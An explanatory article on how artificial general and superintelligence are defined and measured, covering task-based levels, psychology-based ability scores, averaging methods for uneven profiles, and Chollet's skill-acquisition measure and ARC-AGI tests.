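# Artificial general intelligence, artificial superintelligence and better-than-human decisions: what the terms mean

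## The terms and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose competence is about as broad as a person's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all domains. Several companies say they intend to build AGI, yet neither term has an agreed definition. Both compare machines with people, so anyone who uses them has to say which people, at which tasks and by what margin, and writers have given very different answers. A related claim, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has put most plainly, is that machines will eventually make better decisions than people. This claim compares choices rather than abilities and needs its own definitions.

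### Narrow AI and a word for the alternative

Researchers call an AI system narrow if it is competent in only one domain or a few, however strong it is there. For example, a chess program that beats grandmasters cannot read a contract. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving as typical cases, and said that some of these programs did their one job extremely well. Goertzel (2007) believed he got the term "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

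Much of the field assumed that solving narrow problems one at a time would add up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was less true than people believed, because the best way to build one faculty in isolation often differs greatly from the best way to build it as part of a whole. The General Problem Solver, an early program, was less general than its name suggests. It split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with them. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it learned nothing, and its rigid method limited the kinds of problem it could handle. According to Pennachin and Goertzel, general intelligence was the field's original aim, but work on it had acquired a reputation close to that of perpetual motion machines, and it proved so hard that few researchers still pursued it directly.

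The term they chose for the old aim had already appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races between states whose factories and weapons could run without people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human intelligence in practically any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included managing a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. His argument depends on the systems being able to replace people. Gubrud thought that states had always been limited in how fast they could arm because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove this limit.

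The people who spread the term came to it independently of Gubrud. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found the alternatives worse. Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006 (Goertzel remembers 2005). Somebody told Goertzel about Gubrud's paper some years after the naming.

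Goertzel concedes that the name "artificial general intelligence" is flawed, because no real intelligence is totally general. Every system handles some kinds of problem better than others, so generality has to be a matter of degree. Human abilities are uneven too. Pennachin and Goertzel observed that much of human intelligence serves the situations of our evolutionary past, such as social life, vision and movement. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. A machine with different strengths may therefore never be exactly "as general as a person". Gubrud likewise expected AI systems to develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. A pattern of abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others is now called a jagged profile.

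Wang and Goertzel later described AGI roughly as intelligence understood as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. They considered the precise definition part of what the field had to study, and expected different theories to interpret the concept differently.

### Consciousness

Before "AGI" caught on, Kurzweil and others used "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that this implies other AI is weak, an odd word for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. Their more serious objection was that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis he rejected, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. Someone can accept that a machine does everything an accountant does and still deny that it experiences anything, and "strong AI" blurs that difference.

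Most current definitions of AGI concern performance alone. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be conscious, or to have any other trait that their use did not strictly require. Pennachin and Goertzel, by contrast, described their goal as a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", but such language has since become rare. Russell similarly sets consciousness aside when discussing the dangers. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes him as saying that the main worry about highly advanced AI is that it could choose its actions very well, not "spooky emergent consciousness". Whether such machines would be conscious remains an open question, but it does not have to be answered before deciding whether a system meets one of these performance definitions.

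### Tasks, bar, comparator, conditions

Even a definition based only on performance leaves several parameters open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three unstated parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fourth is the performance bar, the level a system must reach.

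Suppose a system translates a news article from German into English, and judges compare its translation with people's without knowing who produced which. They prefer the system's version to those of 99% of adults from an English-speaking country, 60% of bilingual adults and 20% of professional translators. Whether the system is better than people at translation depends on which of these groups it is compared with.

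It far outperforms the general population, mostly because few of those adults ever learned German, but it loses to professionals. The people a system is compared with are called the comparator, and the choice of comparator matters even more when the list of tasks is long. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a working definition of AGI as an AI that automates nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that take months. Such a system would match lawyers at law and chemists at chemistry, so it would have a wider range of expertise than any human without being more skilled than specialists in their own fields. A definition that uses the typical adult as the comparator for every task demands far less, yet people describe both standards as "human-level".

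Even with the same comparison group, a definition can set the bar at different heights. The imaginary translator might outperform half of bilingual adults but not nine in ten, so whether it passes depends on which the definition requires. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their levels of AGI on percentiles of this kind. A definition of a general system also has to set the share of tasks on which the system must reach the bar. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean 51 per cent, and the phrase does not specify whether to count tasks, hours or wages.

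Definitions also differ in which tasks they count. Translating an article is a small part of a translator's job, which may include ringing a client about an ambiguous clause or interpreting in a courtroom, and a system that handles only written text can do neither. METR's definition covers non-physical work, while OpenAI's covers any work with economic value, including bricklaying. A machine that could do every desk job and nothing else would satisfy METR's definition, but whether it satisfied OpenAI's would depend on how much of the economy's value lies in physical work. Some definitions use results instead of tasks. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10 per cent. These figures are poor measures of what a system can do, because they also depend on prices, laws and the speed of adoption.

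Conditions cover time, cost, tools and help. If the professional translators get only one minute a page, which is ample for the machine, the machine may beat nearly all of them. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act during a test. It might supply a glossary and the client's earlier documents, and the system's score could then rise with no change to the model. If a human editor corrects the output, the score measures the editor and the system together. The definition also has to specify which tools people may use. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that humans can solve many sorts of problem only with slow aids such as mathematics and computer programming, so a person with a laptop sets a different standard from a person with a pencil.

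Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Unaided" excludes a system whose work needs a human editor, and "more cheaply" excludes one that costs more than the staff it would replace. The experts' median date was 2047 for that milestone and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event. Those forecasts predate the latest systems, but the 69-year gap is a reason not to quote any AGI forecast without its definition.

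The right setting for each of the four choices depends on the definition's purpose. Gubrud wanted to know when armies and factories could do without people, so he asked whether machines could replace them. An employer cares about cost, while a psychologist comparing minds has good reason to use an ordinary adult as the benchmark and ignore cost. Aguilera Briones applied five families of definition to one stylised claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and the result for the economic family was inconclusive for lack of evidence about machines taking over jobs. Because a single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure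 it.

Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself end the argument, since rival definitions rest on different values. That seems right about what the word should mean. But once somebody has fixed all four choices, we can measure whether a given system meets the definition, though doing so is sometimes expensive.

### Better decisions

Russell (2017), in the talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, predicts that machines will "make better decisions in the real world than we can". He opens with Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest Go players, realising how strong his machine opponent is. Russell says the real world is much bigger and more complicated than a Go board, and much less of it is visible, but it is "still a decision problem". He expects machines to learn to read with understanding and, very soon afterwards, to have read everything people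 have ever written. He bases his prediction on this reading, access to more information, and the ability to look further ahead than humans, which machines had already shown in Go. He makes the same prediction on a lecture slide, under the heading "Eventually…".

The prediction assumes that machines will understand what they read, that their lookahead (working out the consequences of actions several steps ahead before choosing) will carry over from a game with fixed rules to a world without them, and that they will have information people lack. It also leaves open some of the same questions as the definitions of AGI. "We" could mean one person, a panel of experts or a government with its whole civil service, and "the real world" covers many tasks.

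It adds an objective, which those definitions can mostly do without. Readers can judge whether a translation is good, but a decision is good or bad only relative to what it is meant to achieve. Russell therefore defines quality as the expected utility of an action, which is the average worth of its possible outcomes by some stated measure, weighted by their probability. He wrote in Edge that AI's primary goal for nearly all of its history has been to build machines that are better at making decisions, and that this usually means maximising the expectation of a given utility function, which comes from outside the calculation.

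Breadth, height above human level and decision quality are therefore separate properties. The program that beat Lee Sedol had height and decision quality without breadth, because it played Go far above human level and chose moves that were extremely good for winning, but could do nothing else. A pocket calculator has only height, since it does arithmetic better than any person but makes no decisions. A system that performed every office task as well as the median adult would have breadth, and would count as AGI under some definitions, without surpassing a competent professional at anything.

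Height and decision quality can differ outside games. They are easy to confuse because in Go the task consists of decisions, and the stronger player is the one who chooses better. A navigation app with live traffic data may pick a faster route than an experienced taxi driver, but its advantage may disappear if the driver has the same data, since the app chose better because it had more information, not greater skill. Russell's argument counts both information and skill.

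The three properties may still appear together in practice. Gubrud argued that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability". He reasoned that a machine does not tire, has direct access to fast calculation and databases, and can pass its skills to a copy without twenty years of schooling. If he was right, a system that matched people in breadth would exceed them in speed and number from its first day, and a definition of AGI based only on the quality of the work on each task would not account for those advantages.

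## AGI as matching people across tasks or mental abilities

Most definitions of AGI compare the range of things a machine can do with the range people can do. Some use tasks, and count how much of people's work a system does as well as they do. Others require the machine to match people on mental abilities such as memory, reasoning and attention, which psychologists have measured in people for over a century. The results can differ. For example, an assistant that drafts good contracts but can't remember its clients from one day to the next could do well on a list of office tasks and badly on a list of abilities.

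### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". A system that does excellent work only while a person checks each step would not qualify, because it is not autonomous. Nor would a system that only matches people, because it must outperform them. "Most" is vague, and the charter does not specify which humans a system must outperform, so the bar could be the average worker or the best one.

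Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, examined this definition along with eight others. They liked that it focuses on results rather than mechanisms, and that economic value offers a possible yardstick. They objected that some activities we associate with intelligence have no clear price. A novel's sales may indirectly reflect artistic creativity, and a chief executive's career may indirectly reflect emotional intelligence, but it is unclear whether economic value fully captures either.

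They also pointed out that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it. This objection seems stronger against definitions based on profits or growth than against the charter, because a trial can show that a system outperforms people at a job before anyone deploys it.

OpenAI now puts less weight on the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's new principles focus more on the present and less on a future AGI than its charter did.

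### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is how well a system does a task compared with people (performance), and the other is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level (generality). They left out physical tasks but included metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They rate a system by what it can do in a demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it.

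| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as placed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | online piecework done by people |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
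| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet; this would be ASI |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. People can still disagree about who has the relevant skill. Judges preferred the imaginary translator's work to that of 60% of bilingual adults and 20% of professional translators. The system is therefore Competent if every bilingual adult has the relevant skill, but not if only professionals do.

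To receive a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depend on factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI. They called their ratings approximate because a firm classification would need a standard set of test tasks, which did not exist.

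Rival uses of "AGI" fall far apart on the grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Those models count as Emerging AGI on the grid. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI fitted most earlier definitions, and that the charter's threshold was closer to Exceptional AGI, which requires a system to do at least as well as 99% of skilled adults at most tasks.

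Writers who adopt one of the levels may still change its definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates AGI with Competent AGI but describes this as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, without the word "skilled". This makes the standard much lower for specialised tasks such as translating German, which most adults cannot do at all.

### Degrees of generality

The grid has six levels of performance but only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. Their scale runs from G.0 to G.5. A G.0 system can do nothing in any domain. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, and a G.2 system masters a family of closely related tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers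 several domains that call on different mental abilities, G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving combines many related tasks. Both would count simply as narrow on the grid. The difference matters to regulators, who are among the paper's intended readers. A specialised system can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to disrupt several sectors at once, while a general one may spread a fault from one field to another.

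Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which already allows for degrees, so the objection applies to their two columns and not to their concept. The finer scale is still coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both rated G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher for autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Telling G.3 from G.4 also requires counting domains, so somebody must first decide what the domains are.

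### Choosing the tasks

That decision can settle the result before any test begins. Suppose a system handles written material well but cannot follow video, and two firms each make an honest list of 100 tasks their staff do. At an insurance firm, 80 of the tasks involve only text, and the system does most of the 100 as well as the staff. At a film studio, only 30 involve only text, and the same system fails to match the staff on most of the list.

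Two people who agree about the work can still reach different counts if they divide it into tasks differently. If the insurer lists letters of complaint, condolence and reference as three tasks instead of one, the share of written tasks goes up. Counting hours or wages instead of tasks would make the division matter less. But wages give no weight to unpaid work such as raising one's own children, which takes a good deal of intelligence.

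Morris and colleagues noted that Shane Legg's early description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, did not specify which tasks or which people. They advised choosing tasks that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons, even where these are harder to score automatically than standard benchmarks.

They also considered five tests from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. They thought failing some of these might show that a system was not an AGI, but doubted passing all five would show that it was. The kitchen test also requires a robot body, which their own definition does not.

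The choice of tasks partly reflects what the chooser values. The table of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes Attard-Frost's description of intelligence, in both people and machines, as "value-dependent cognitive performance". Aguilera Briones emphasises that whoever sets the definition also has the power to determine when somebody can announce that AGI has arrived, and that such an announcement can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Outsiders have reason to check a criterion if its author profits from it, though the profit doesn't make the criterion wrong. If outsiders drew up the list of tasks before the test, nobody could tailor it to a particular system, but they too would have to decide which tasks to include.

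### Ten abilities from psychology

Another way to limit this freedom is to use a list that psychologists drew up for a different purpose. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies almost all the major intelligence tests given to individuals.

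Psychologists derived the map mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, if people's scores on two memory tests are more closely related to each other than to their scores on a hearing test, the memory tests belong in one group and the hearing test in another. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

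Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding and manipulating information) | 2 | 4 |
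| Long-term memory storage (learning and keeping new information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling what is stored, without inventions) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed (doing simple tasks quickly) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each score is a sum of smaller ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), theory of mind, which means working out what other people know and think (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, missing two for induction and the one for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to work out a hidden sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong".

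One retrieval question is about the strategy behind Napoleon's supposed victory in South Africa, where he never campaigned. Both models earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the 4 points for not making things up. Storage tests use everyday requests, such as repeating yesterday's grocery list.

The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it also makes scoring less consistent, since two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

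A score of 100% is also more demanding than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, including calculus and keeping a musical beat. Many graduates would lose points on both. But the list does not require the combined specialist knowledge of all educated people, and it leaves out physical skill.

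The score also doesn't measure economic usefulness. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the reported criterion of $100 billion in profit because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They reserve the term "replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both of which now have successors, so the 57% total describes a 2025 model rather than the current state of the field.

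### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind group that includes Morris and Legg published its own list of ten faculties, drawn from psychology and neuroscience, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The group argues that existing benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, use several basic faculties together.

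The two lists overlap but would not produce the same result, so psychology narrows the choice of list but doesn't settle it. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Burnell and colleagues also list attention and metacognition as separate faculties, but not mathematics.

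Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and they should be private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). Finally, evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each estimate is.

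The result is ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues regard a system below the median on any faculty as significantly weak, and expect one above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They would want further scrutiny before concluding more, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

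Probably few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be, which is one half multiplied by itself ten times. Human abilities are correlated, which raises the share. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A machine that passed would be more evenly capable than most people in the sample, even if it scored only slightly above the median on each faculty.

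The framework is still a plan. The paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including the model's harness (its built-in tools and other surrounding software), because people will use it in that form and outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They concede that, awkwardly, this makes the same model "more intelligent" when somebody gives it better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its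 memory. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well both can search.

### Jagged profiles and averages

GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. *From AGI to ASI* gives a reason to expect the first AGI to be uneven too. Current models already exceed people in many respects but lack generality, so by the time one reaches the human level on most tasks, it will be superhuman on many.

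A single total can hide such a pattern. Suppose a system scores 100% on eight of ten abilities and zero on the other two. Its mean score is 80%, its minimum is 0%, and it would meet a rule that requires good scores on most abilities, as Morris and colleagues require for tasks. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the system is nearly an AGI, far from one, or already one, depending on how they combine the scores.

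In a mean, ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use a sum, which has the same property, but warn against relying on it alone. They write that a system with a total of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. That comparison fits their warning better than it fits their sum, in which strong abilities can make up for weak ones.

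*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes replacing the mean with a family of averages that penalise gaps to different degrees. Each is calculated by raising every score to a power p, taking the mean of the results, and raising that mean to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. With p = 1/2, the eight scores of 100 in the example become 10 each and the two zeros stay at zero, so the mean is 8 and the final score is 64%. As p falls towards zero, the average approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score.

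Fourati considers the minimum too crude, because it stays the same when any ability except the weakest improves. His proposed score is the average over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the example, this comes to about 27%, against a mean of 80%. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati worked with a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

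These results depend on how one treats scores of zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down, which is the only reason GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero. The choice of number can change the result greatly, even between values too close for any memory test to tell apart. In the example, replacing each zero with 1% gives a geometric mean of about 40%, while replacing it with 0.001% gives 10%.

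Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24% with its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on it, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. But this comparison covers only two models, and a percentage of puzzles solved has no fixed relation to a percentage of human ability, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

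A simpler remedy is to set a minimum for every ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a system's worst result in each family of abilities to reach a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the system with two zeros fails, while one that scores 55% on everything passes despite its much lower mean. This avoids sensitivity to tiny numbers, but somebody has to justify the thresholds.

All these proposals assume that strengths cannot fully make up for gaps. Fourati supports this by noting that weak working memory can hold back a person's reasoning and learning, and that in engineering one poor component can limit a whole machine. The assumption is plausible when a job needs several abilities at once. For example, an assistant that reasons perfectly but never learns a client's preferences will keep making the same mistakes.

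Gaps in some other abilities may matter less. A blind person scores zero on vision tests and so, under a strict minimum, would have no general intelligence, which is absurd. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that a machine may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

Whether one ability can stand in for another is partly a matter of fact. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which engineers use a model's strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can take in at once. They consider this computationally demanding and expect it to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. If they are right, GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage matters little in a task that takes an hour but a great deal in one that takes a month. The fair penalty for a weakness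 would then depend on the length of the task, which a fixed formula leaves out.

### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ. People share the same basic kind of brain, so a short test can indicate a broad ability. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits, for example, can probably handle other tasks that need the same memory. This inference is weaker for a machine, because a developer can train it on the tested skill alone. François Chollet has argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data, rather than intelligence. GPT-5 is excellent at mathematics but has no memory of yesterday, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

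There is some evidence of a common factor in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, who found that many capabilities of AI systems rise together with the computing power used in their initial training. But this does not show that machine abilities fall into the same ten groups as human ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on human testing, even though that research has had a definition all along.

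Hendrycks and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They add that testing abilities separately can reveal a weakness that a system would work around on a broader task. They admit that their list is incomplete and that its examples are in English and tied to one culture. They weight the abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but accept that other weightings would be reasonable.

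Burnell and colleagues concede it is likely that some parts of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have processes people lack. Some systems already perceive by laser ranging, and language models take in text without seeing or hearing it. The researchers respond that their framework concerns what a system accomplishes, not how, and that it is a starting point for revision. They expect that a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would leave a system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do, but they call this a hypothesis and say it still needs testing.

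These replies are good enough for a definition, because if AGI means matching people, a list of what people can do is the right standard even for a machine that works quite differently. But the replies do not justify using the scores to predict how a system will perform at work. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the actual job.

The human categories can still affect the score. Hendrycks and colleagues separate working memory from long-term storage, as psychologists do, so a model that keeps everything in its context window gets no credit for storage. Burnell and colleagues suspect that this division is specific to the human brain, and would test only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They could give full credit to a model that reliably repeated last week's grocery list from a very long context, although Hendrycks and colleagues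 would call this a contortion.

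## AGI as the ability to learn and succeed at unfamiliar tasks

Once developers know which tasks or abilities a definition of AGI covers, they can train a system on exactly those. Some researchers therefore ask how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed measuring how well an agent does across every environment a computer could simulate.

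### Skill that developers can buy

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligence lies in skills or in the ability to gain them. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was more interested in tasks that nobody had prepared the machine for. Chollet (2019) sided with McCarthy in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine because its developers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data.

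He gives the example of a program that stores game situations in a huge table, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and plays the move stored with it. Developers can generate unlimited practice data for a video game, so with a big enough table this program could play any video game well. But adding entries never improves its ability to deal with something new, which depends entirely on its fixed rule for judging similarity.

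OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had some of the same weakness. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that they could have used to learn something else. When a chess program plays well, that general ability may have been in the engineers who wrote it rather than in the program.

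### Measuring the efficiency of learning

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes the following amount to a system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches after training. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, measured as a share of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. A system that has to see the same facts many times accumulates more experience than a fast learner, so it scores lower for the same skill.

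Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the behaviour needed to do well on the test differs from the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Suppose a system must label points on a line as true or false, and in training −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the answer right. If the simplest rule had also worked on the test, the difficulty would have been zero and the task would have added nothing to the score.

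Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill level of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.8. The first needs 0.6 of experience, so it scores (1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 1. The second needs 1.4, so it scores (1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 + 1.4), or 0.5. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might receive and over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each task by how much we value it.

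Chollet does not claim that this is the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. The doubt seems fair, because a surgeon near retirement may learn new techniques more slowly than a student, yet we would hardly call her less intelligent for that reason alone. Her patients also have no reason to care how many operations she needed to become good. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when we only want a system to do a particular task. His definition matters when we want a system to handle situations its makers did not foresee.

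### ARC-AGI-3

The formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can compute, so Chollet also designed a practical test. Each task in the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To be fair to both people and machines, the tasks assume only the knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry that humans seem to have from birth or soon after.

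The first two versions of the test eventually became vulnerable to targeted training, the problem they were meant to avoid. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it does not show how much the material raised its score.

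The third version replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player acts by pressing one of five keys, pressing an undo key or clicking on a cell, though not every game allows all of these actions. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. A model is told only, in a short prompt, that it is playing a game and should try to win. The player has to experiment, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

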